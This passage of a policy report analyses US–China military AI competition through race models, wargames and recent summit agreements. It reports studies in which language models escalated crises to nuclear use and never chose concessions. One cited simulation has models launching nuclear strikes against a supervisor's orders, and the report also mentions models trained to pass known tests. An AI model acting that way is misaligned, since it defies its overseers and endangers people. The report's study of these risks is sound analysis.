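Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. When no capabilities are known, each of n teams chooses s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. For two teams with μ = e = 1, s and the risk of disaster are both one half. The other figures in this table follow from the formulas for the remaining cases.

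| Situation | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Capability matters twice as much (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half the enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The risk falls when skill matters more than risk-taking and when the teams care less about losing. Adding teams usually raises it. Surprisingly, the risk also rises when everyone's capability is known, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. A leader that is far in front can be careful without losing its lead.

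Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, applied similar reasoning to states racing for a powerful military technology, where a disaster would harm them all. In their model, races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance does more to raise the chance of victory. They also found that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but have more reason to cut corners when they learn they are close.

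Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first team to finish wins for good and that the others cannot copy it. If rivals can catch up within months, finishing first is worth less, so teams have less reason to take risks to do it. Imitation should therefore make each race safer.

But fast cycles mean more races. Suppose that each new generation of a system carries a 2 percent risk of a serious accident because of hurried testing. With one generation every five years, the risk over five years is 2 percent. With one every three months, there are 20 generations in five years, and the risk of at least one accident is about 33 percent. Frequent releases could also lower the risk by helping engineers learn from failures, if the failures stay small and the engineers have time to study them.

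The most worrying case is two deeply hostile countries with similar capabilities. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a weak or only moderately hostile follower holds back a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader, but a capable and very hostile one may not wait. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, points to another of their results, that investing in safety can raise the overall risk by encouraging states to deploy immature systems sooner. Chinese frontier models are only months behind American ones, so the two countries are close enough for these warnings to apply, at least in the software they take from commercial companies.

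*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models companies whose competition pushes AI towards a shared disaster. When the danger is high compared with the profits, each company would prefer to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If they cannot observe each other well, they enter a war of attrition in which each keeps going and hopes the others will stop first. Governments with secret military programmes would find it even harder to check who has stopped.

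*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for the idea that the follower takes the greater risks. However, decisions in an idealised game differ greatly from those in a defence ministry, where many officials can object and the people who cut corners may not be the ones who worry about losing the race.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

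Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang think the threat of sabotage could keep the race under control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), their paper, calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction". In their account, if one state tried to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would damage the project before it succeeded. They could launch cyber-attacks on the computers training the model or, in the extreme case, bomb the data centre. Each state knows that the others can do this, so none makes the attempt.

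The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishing an attack after it has happened. Here a state has to act before its rival succeeds, so it must know how close the rival is. Hatz reports a common objection to comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, which is that AI development is digital and hard to detect. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not whether the model inside is a week or two years from a breakthrough. A state may therefore attack an ordinary commercial project on suspicion, or act too late because it waited for proof.

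The sabotage might also fail. Mueller's chapter on attacks against AI projects lists defences, including concealment, stronger protection and spare facilities. An AI industry has many weak points, so an attacker can choose the easiest, but the damage may not last. Wrecking a data centre achieves little if the developer has a copy of the model's weights elsewhere and can rent other computers.

Deterrence becomes harder still when nobody can prove who was responsible. A missile strike on an American data centre would be obvious, but a corrupted training run could look like an engineering mistake. Mueller also points out that an opponent can learn from a clear red line how far it can safely go, but may not believe a vague threat. The two countries could therefore end up in a steady exchange of small, deniable attacks, any of which might do more damage than its planners intended.

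Hatz also reports that Baum and colleagues suggest states could threaten retaliation for attacks on essential AI infrastructure, so that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully. By contrast, the proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang depends on data centres remaining vulnerable. A government that adopted both policies would have to convince its rival that sabotage was acceptable in one case and a cause for war in another.

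The case for sabotage is strongest if the first superintelligence would give its owner lasting dominance. Fearon doubts that it would, because nuclear weapons would still deter an invasion. Mueller adds that China might be content to let American companies build it first and then copy their work, in which case sabotage would destroy what China hoped to steal. If leads in AI are short, an attack that delays a rival by six months gains too little to justify its large risk.

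### Arms races and war in the historical record

Wallace's 1979 study, the source of the strict definition of an arms race, covered 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that took place during an arms race (82 percent) and 3 of the other 71 (4 percent).

The political scientist Paul Diehl challenged this result in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look* (1983). Wallace had counted each pair of opponents in the world wars as a separate case, which gave those wars great weight in the total. Diehl combined such cases and used a simpler measure of a mutual build-up, which required both states to increase military spending by at least 8 percent a year for three years. He found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war. Ten of the 13 wars in his data did not follow such a build-up.

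Later research has mostly found a link, though a weaker one than Wallace's. Sample (1997) re-examined the disagreement and concluded that mutual build-ups make escalation more likely. Her later work found the link in the years before the Second World War but not after, and nuclear weapons are one likely reason. In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) started from long-running rivalries instead of disputes, so they could include arms races that never led to a crisis. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely.

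None of these studies can easily separate cause from effect, because states that expect a war have good reason to arm for it. If two governments build up their forces in 1912 and fight in 1914, the buildup may have caused the war, or hostility between them may have caused both the buildup and the war.

The studies also measure how fast spending grew, not how soon weapons became obsolete. Battleships from the Anglo-German race could serve for many years, while a drone may be obsolete within a year. The United States and China do not yet meet Wallace's definition of an arms race, so his 82 percent is not an estimate of their risk of war. A closer test would compare temporary technological leads of different sizes and lengths, and it would have to include those that nobody used to start a war.

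## What wargames and simulated crises show

Researchers have few historical cases of brief technological leads to study, and none in AI between two nuclear powers, so they use wargames to simulate them. Players act as leaders or commanders in a fictional crisis, and umpires or fixed rules determine the result of each move. Researchers now also use language models as players, so they can run hundreds of games instead of a handful.

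### Machine speed and weapons without crews

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, describes an exploratory wargame about a Pacific crisis involving autonomous weapons. The speed of these weapons led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also showed resolve by changing how much freedom their machines had. A commander might, for example, let a missile battery fire without approval to warn that any attack will bring an automatic response. The signal works only if the opponent notices the change and understands it. Wong and colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at reading such signals, especially signs that the other side wants to de-escalate.

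They also concluded that crewed weapons may deter better than uncrewed ones. A likely reason is that sinking a crewed ship kills sailors, which makes it hard for a government not to respond, while shooting down a drone costs only money. The hundreds of thousands of drones the Pentagon wants might therefore help defend Taiwan without doing much to convince China that an attack would bring the United States into the war. This possibility comes from one game, and other players might have behaved differently.

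Later games suggest that people are reluctant to give machines full control. Between August 2023 and November 2024, people from government, the military, industry and universities played the *AI GONE AWRY Game* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, 2024) for Stanford University's Hoover Institution, deciding how to use a new AI tool in a crisis over Taiwan. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes a Hoover game on the same subject that the journalist Joshua Keating joined in autumn 2025. Political staffers and China specialists in Washington played China's top commanders, who could turn on a system to coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the region. The system had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat.

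Every group required a human to approve each shot, however dangerous the crisis became. In Keating's game the system malfunctioned anyway and killed Americans. The accident was scripted, so it isn't evidence of how often such systems fail. The players' caution is more informative, but they were Americans playing Chinese officers, and real Chinese officers might rely on AI more heavily.

### Not knowing what a rival's AI can do

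The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a more controlled test. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two games in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players led Green, a fictional nuclear power whose ally had a territorial dispute with Purple, another nuclear power. Purple's moves, which the organisers had decided in advance, escalated over three rounds and ended with large conventional strikes on Green's own forces.

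The organisers divided the players at random into two groups. They gave one group an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities and told the other only that Purple had AI of unknown quality. The two groups chose similar strategies in the first round and gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear war throughout the game. In the third round, however, the group that knew less about Purple's AI chose stronger conventional attacks to make up for its lack of information.

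Real leaders would often be in the same position when adaptation cycles are short, because their intelligence would be outdated. The result suggests that fast cycles could make a conventional war more violent, even if they do not make one more likely to start. But the experiment had about 15 players in each group, so it could detect only large effects.

CSIS also takes the similar strategies as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. The game could not test that view, because both groups faced a rival with AI. Testing it would require a comparison with games against a rival without AI. CSIS suggests this for future research, along with games in which one side has better AI than the other.

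### Language models in command

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of invented countries. Hirsh (2025), in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, lists the five models as GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2 and Llama-2 Chat. Most of them escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some started arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear war.

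*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a two-move crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. Models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the others, the models could be more aggressive, depending on the model and its instructions. Asking a model to write out a discussion between the players gave different results from asking it directly for the team's decision. The models failed to reflect differences in the players' backgrounds and preferences, so they were poor substitutes for particular people.

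One game, run by George Mason University's National Security Institute in December 2024, had the opposite result. A human team and an AI team each played the US National Security Council in a Taiwan crisis. The institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) reports that the humans consistently raised the stakes, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation.

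*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the most detailed study, uses newer models. It had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear superpowers in two-player games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Every turn, both sides announced an intention and at the same time chose an action, which did not have to match it. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to simulate an accident. In 12 of the games, the models knew that play would end after a certain turn.

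| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% (both by accident) |

The third row may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because the levels above tactical use include threats of a strategic strike. Still, the models treated nuclear weapons as ordinary tools of coercion. They never chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing. After one side threatened or carried out a nuclear attack, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

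GPT-5.2 changed most when it faced a deadline. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. In one game, Claude had almost won by turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Payne cautions that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios could explain part of the change.

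GPT-5.2's behaviour under these deadlines is better evidence about a follower that expects the leader's advantage to become permanent than about one facing a short-lived lead. A country that is six months behind can wait for the gap to close, but GPT-5.2 could not, because the game was about to end and make its loss permanent.

### Why the models escalate

It is hard to say whether newer models are more dangerous than older ones, because the games differ so much. Rivera and colleagues rarely saw nuclear use. It was common in Payne's games, but Payne placed the models in a nuclear crisis from the start.

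The format of a test seems to affect the results at least as much as the model does. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on 76 written crises with five possible responses to each. The share of answers that involved a nuclear threat or nuclear use was lowest for the Chinese model ERNIE, at 8 percent, and highest for Z.ai's GLM, at 23 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose not to escalate 58 percent of the time, more than any other model, but it also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9 percent. Seven of the eight models picked nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

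Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times and shuffled the order of the options. All five answers matched on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. An officer who consulted a model only once could easily mistake a chance answer for one it gives consistently.

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the rules of AI wargames cause much of the escalation. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, both played by AI. The players could make any move they liked instead of choosing from a menu, and at first they set their own goals. They avoided war, and did so again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons that tilted the balance slightly in its favour. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

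Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie offered a different explanation in War on the Rocks: the text used to train language models contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation. Both explanations could be partly right. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they propose several hundred runs with one model and one scenario to separate the effects of goals and menus.

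If the problem comes from the training text, it will affect any military that uses these models for advice. If it comes from the goals, commanders could reduce the risk by changing their instructions, but in a war they would probably tell the software to win.

### Games in which one side gains an advantage

Red's new weapons are the closest any of these AI games came to giving one side a sudden technical lead, and they did not start a war. But the lead was small and had no end date, so Red had no reason to hurry.

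Payne's "Power Transition" games did include a sense of urgency, with a rising power facing a declining one and instructions that the rising power's opportunity might not come again. The models wrote about closing windows of opportunity in every one of these games. This is weak evidence that they worked out the logic of preventive war for themselves, since the instructions had supplied much of it. The idea of a closing window also did not always produce aggression, as GPT-5.2 mostly remained cautious in these games, which had no deadline.

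*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise in which human players advised the US president. They first learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had already built AGI and asked the government for help. Players wanted a quick way to find out whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Those who expected one recommended a more aggressive response, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

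This is the best available evidence that beliefs about how long a lead will last affect decisions, and it fits the theory that lasting advantages are more dangerous than brief ones. But the participants already held these beliefs before the exercise, and those who favoured a hard line against China may also have been more inclined to believe in a lasting advantage.

In *Intelligence Rising*, another game, teams play governments and AI companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 players, including former officials and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced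 that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. This was the moderator's judgement, not a decision by the Chinese team.

An advantage of a few days could also matter if it came at the right moment. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 exercise, set during a Taiwan crisis in summer 2027, in which members of two congressional committees defended the United States against an AI agent playing China. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets for cyberattack. Five were traditional targets, such as ports and railways, and five were related to AI.

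The agent first attacked West Coast ports, disrupting them for three to five days when the United States needed them to send forces to the Pacific. Over the next two moves it shifted towards logistics software that the American team had left undefended. The agent used each American defence to choose its next target. This was a small-scale adaptation cycle, though the organisers' rules set its speed and the amount of damage. CSIS had also trained the agent on more than 150 past Chinese operations, so it reflects China's past methods better than any new ones China might invent.

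### What games cannot measure

Wargames are good at showing how a crisis could get worse and what players overlook, such as the undefended software in the CSIS exercise. They cannot show how often such a crisis would happen. An accident occurred in 86 percent of Payne's games, but that figure depends on the probability Payne wrote into the program. Many games also begin with a crisis already under way, so they leave out the disputes that never get that far. League and Dawson add that players tend to act more readily than real leaders do.

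Repetition removes only some of these problems. League and Dawson compare a biased model to a scale with a butcher's thumb on it. Weighing the same steak a hundred times gives a precise but wrong answer. In their Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened, apparently because the models were repeating history. A model playing China could likewise repeat what analysts have written about an invasion of Taiwan instead of responding to the situation in the game.

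The results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 two months after Payne's paper on GPT-5.2 appeared, and a military that updates its software as fast as the Pentagon intends would soon be using a model that nobody had tested this way.

### An experiment on the length of a lead

None of these studies varied how long an advantage lasts. An experiment similar to the 2023 CSIS games could do so. Each team would lead the United States or China in a crisis over Taiwan against an opponent whose moves the organisers had fixed in advance. One side would be about to deploy an AI targeting system that greatly improved its chance of winning. The organisers would decide at random whether the team or its opponent had the system, and whether an effective countermeasure would arrive after three months or ten years, and would keep everything else the same.

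The theory of preventive war predicts opposite effects for the two roles:

| | Countermeasure after three months | Countermeasure after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Team that has the system | More likely to attack, before the lead ends | Less likely to attack, because it can wait |
| Team whose opponent has the system | Less likely to attack, because the gap will close | More likely to attack, before the system is ready |

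The organisers would record whether and when each team attacked, raised its nuclear alert level or offered a concession. Suppose changing the length of the lead raises the share of teams that attack from 20 to 40 percent. The experiment would need about 82 teams for each of the four cells in the table, or 328 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. With four people per team, that is about 1,300 people, compared with 29 players in the CSIS games.

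A written version for individuals would need only 328 people, though it would lose the arguments within each team. Language models could first play several hundred trial games to reveal confusing instructions. Another group of human players should receive no date for the countermeasure, since real leaders would have to guess how long a lead would last.

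## What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have no treaty on military AI. Their leaders agreed in 2024 that people should control the use of nuclear weapons, and in 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. American officials say the leaders have also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, but China's published account doesn't mention this.

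### From Lima to Shenzhen

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting. The leaders did not define human control or provide for inspections. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, Qi (2026), who teaches international relations at Peking University, calls the statement an important political foundation for reducing risks together.

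President Trump met Xi three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the Beijing meeting led to a trade council. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed in the first two meetings to describe their relations as a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The term is used here in the loosest sense that Acton lists, general harmony between nations, and includes trade and drug enforcement.

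The two countries agreed on their arrangements for AI in Washington. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) kept to "artificial intelligence". The two accounts match on the substance, which makes the dialogue and the channel the most firmly established results of 2026.

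Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump was vaguer, telling NBC that both leaders wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition".

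In China's account, Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's view, not as a joint decision. Neither its report nor the longer Chinese-language version connects the statement with weapons or armed forces. The Chinese-language version mentions superintelligence once, in a list of areas where Trump proposed more cooperation, alongside farm products and energy. Xi had already called for human control of AI at the White House in September, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *'AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे'* (2026), so the Shenzhen meeting did not visibly change China's position.

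| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | People control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for incidents | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | People involved in military decisions that use AI | Xi called for human control of AI in general |

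China's silence is a reason to doubt Bessent's account, because Beijing did publish the nuclear commitment in 2024. Bessent could still be right, since Xi may have agreed in conversation to something his government preferred not to publish.

Neither government appears to have released a joint text. Bessent told CNBC that "it says that both sides agree", which could refer to an unpublished document or just be imprecise speech. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week later, neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

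### What "major military actions" covers

Besides the sentence about "any military decisions", Bessent gave two other descriptions of the agreement in the same interview. He said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" and that no "major military operation" should start without a human. Nobody has publicly defined "major".

The two leaders probably had large attacks in mind rather than every military decision. A rule that put a person into every decision would forbid the automatic mode of the Phalanx, a gun that American warships have carried since 1980. In this mode, the gun can detect and shoot at incoming missiles without waiting for approval, because a sailor may have only seconds to react. Neither navy is likely to have accepted a rule that forbade this.

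The word "involved" can be interpreted even more broadly. A drone whose pilot picks the target and leaves the final approach to machine vision would satisfy any of Bessent's versions. Much less human involvement might also satisfy them. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Officers presumably had longer than that for each decision because many worked at the same time, but nothing Bessent described sets a minimum time or requires the person to see the evidence behind a recommendation.

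As far as anyone can tell, the agreement doesn't require either military to change what it does. Pentagon policy already requires human judgment over the use of force, and Qi notes that certain autonomous weapons need senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding. China has long said that military AI should stay under human control. The agreement might still help officials in either country argue against handing a decision to software.

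### The summits and the United Nations

In wider talks, both countries have become less willing to sign even non-binding statements. In 2023, they both endorsed a call for responsible military use of AI at a summit in The Hague, the first in a series started by the Netherlands and South Korea. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action" and China did not. At the summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the declaration, but the United States and China did not.

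The United States voted for the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, but two years later it voted against a similar one that more than 150 countries supported. China abstained both times.

Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Decisions need consensus, so a single government can block them. The United States has resisted a new binding treaty and argues that the laws of war already apply.

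China says it supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but only on a narrow class of them. In a 2022 paper it listed five characteristics of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons: they are lethal, work without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to fall under the ban, adding an off switch would exempt it. Few commanders want a weapon they cannot switch off, so China would give up little under such a ban.

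At the APEC meeting in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi urged coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China has not offered to let anyone inspect its military AI, though Xi's position sounds more cooperative than Trump's.

### Why fast-changing software is hard to limit

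Arms control is easiest when inspectors can count the weapons and the weapons stay the same for years. New START, which expired in February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each. About 21 months passed between the first round of talks in 2009 and the treaty's entry into force in 2011, and the missiles hardly changed in that time. Bendett estimated that drones in Ukraine are revised once every two weeks to three months, which would mean between seven and 45 revisions in 21 months.

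A treaty that limits one type of system can be out of date before it takes effect. If governments had agreed in 2023 to limit radio-controlled attack drones, the limit would not have covered the fibre-optic models of 2024. A broader definition, such as any small aircraft able to carry explosives, would include millions of civilian drones.

Counting drones is nearly pointless as a check on their targeting software, because a drone looks the same with or without it. A military can copy a targeting program onto 10,000 drones overnight, or delete it before an inspection and reinstall it the next day.

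In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Fujimoto and Benz of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, compare this with a problem that nuclear inspectors solved. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. The measurement showed whether a missile was legal without revealing how to build its warheads.

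No such instrument exists for AI. Researchers are trying to predict what a model will do from its internal structure, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept. An inspector would have to run the software or read its code, and would then know enough to copy it or fool it. A country that expects its lead to last only six months could lose that lead through one inspection.

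Fujimoto and Benz cite two more difficulties from an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons. AI infrastructure is also less visible, because much of the work happens in small laboratories and computing clusters. The second point fits drone software better than frontier models, whose data centres are visible from space.

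Short-lived advantages may also make it easier to disclose military records after a delay, because a country loses little by revealing tactics that no longer work. Each side could record who approved each attack and run the record through a hash function, which turns a file into a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Each side would give the other the code immediately and the record a year later. The other side could then check that nobody had altered the record in the meantime, but not that it was originally true.

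### Rules on use and nuclear command

A rule can limit how a technology is used without defining the technology. For example, a rule that a person must approve every attack on a crewed ship would apply equally to this year's drones and next year's. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, whose 2024 paper Fujimoto and Benz discuss, proposed banning the use of autonomous weapons without human involvement and agreeing on definitions for levels of autonomy.

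Such a rule is hard to enforce because an outside observer can see the explosion but can't tell whether anyone approved the strike. The pressure to break the rule is also greatest when fighting is heaviest. If an enemy jams the radio link, a drone that chooses its own target can keep fighting, but one that needs approval can't attack.

A rule on use is better suited to nuclear weapons. Leaders already want to make the launch decision themselves, and giving it to a machine would add danger for little advantage. This is probably why Biden and Xi could agree that humans should make the decision, even though they disagreed about so much else.

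But their statement covers only the final decision. The Pentagon's strategy for linking its command networks has five lines of effort, and Fujimoto and Benz point out that one is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. AI in those networks could select and interpret the warnings that a president sees. The president would still decide, but perhaps on the basis of a false alarm. Qi likewise argues that AI enters nuclear decisions at many points, so the problem is not simply one of "controlling the button".

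The two countries could extend the 2024 statement by promising never to rely on AI alone to warn that an attack has begun. Neither could check the other's compliance, but each would have its own reason to keep the promise, because a false alarm in either country would endanger both.

### Incident channels and shared tests

Fujimoto and Benz suspect it is too early for formal AI arms control. They point to confidence-building measures, which the Cold War rivals used to reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting weapons. The incident channel agreed in September is one such measure.

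Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. But according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements do not specify who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert. His description seems to fit accidents with commercial models, such as a model escaping its developer's control. A channel built for such accidents might not reach the right naval officers if an autonomous boat strayed towards a foreign warship.

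Qi more specifically proposes a military channel that should only establish whether an AI-related anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", without trying to settle a crisis or assign blame. The two sides would agree in advance on what to exchange, including when the incident happened, which sector it affected, how confident they were about who caused it, any signs of deception and what they were doing to contain it.

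In the case of the stray boat, China might report that it had lost contact at 14:10, suspected a false navigation signal and had ordered nearby boats back to port. American officers could compare the reported time and movements with their own radar tracks. China could still lie, but a detailed false report would be harder to sustain than a general assurance that the boat had malfunctioned.

Even a well-designed channel is useless if the other side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese leaders have often suspended military contacts when relations were bad, which is when both countries need them.

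The two countries may also share testing standards. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Qi suggests only "limited and localized sharing" in the future.

A country can share a test for AI systems without sharing the systems themselves. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations by Xu and colleagues in which 12 language models took catastrophic actions without instruction, in some cases launching nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Models with stronger reasoning were not reliably safer. American and Chinese laboratories could run the same scenarios on their own models and discuss only the method. But a developer could train its model to pass a known test, and neither country could confirm the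 other's scores, so the exchange would mostly help militaries that already want to find faults in their own systems.

### Chinese and American accounts of the race

The Chinese government blames the United States for the wider military competition. Its 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, says Washington "provoked and intensified competition among major countries" and is innovating in pursuit of absolute military superiority. A 2021 Chinese position paper on military AI urges states not to seek such an advantage but does not name the United States.

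Qi divides the responsibility more evenly. He writes that the United States wants to speed up military AI to preserve its advantages, and that China says it does not seek an AI arms race. But he thinks neither country is willing to look weak. Each new deployment by one pressures the other to spend as much or more, and they could "win the race but lose security".

He adds that both countries want to use the technology to change the situation in their favour, not just to protect what they have, so this is not simply a security dilemma. This view is gloomier than Jervis's, because two states that only want safety can reassure each other by showing that their weapons are defensive. If both hope to gain something, better information about intentions may confirm their fears.

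American officials make the same charge against China. When Hicks announced Replicator in 2023, she presented it as a response to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. AsiaOne reports that after Shenzhen, Bessent argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Days before the summit, his government had tightened chip controls, which Beijing could equally cite as evidence that Washington was driving the competition.

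It is hard to settle which side started the race, because each can point to an earlier move by the other. Spending offers a limited test. If China were mainly reacting to the United States year by year, its budget should rise and fall with American decisions, but its announced rate of budget growth has barely changed in four years. That looks more like a long-term plan, though the plan may itself rest on expectations about the United States.

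Each country would also want these systems even if the other were not building them. The PLA wants software to help officers who struggle to make decisions, and the Pentagon wants cheap drones because of what it saw in the war in Ukraine.
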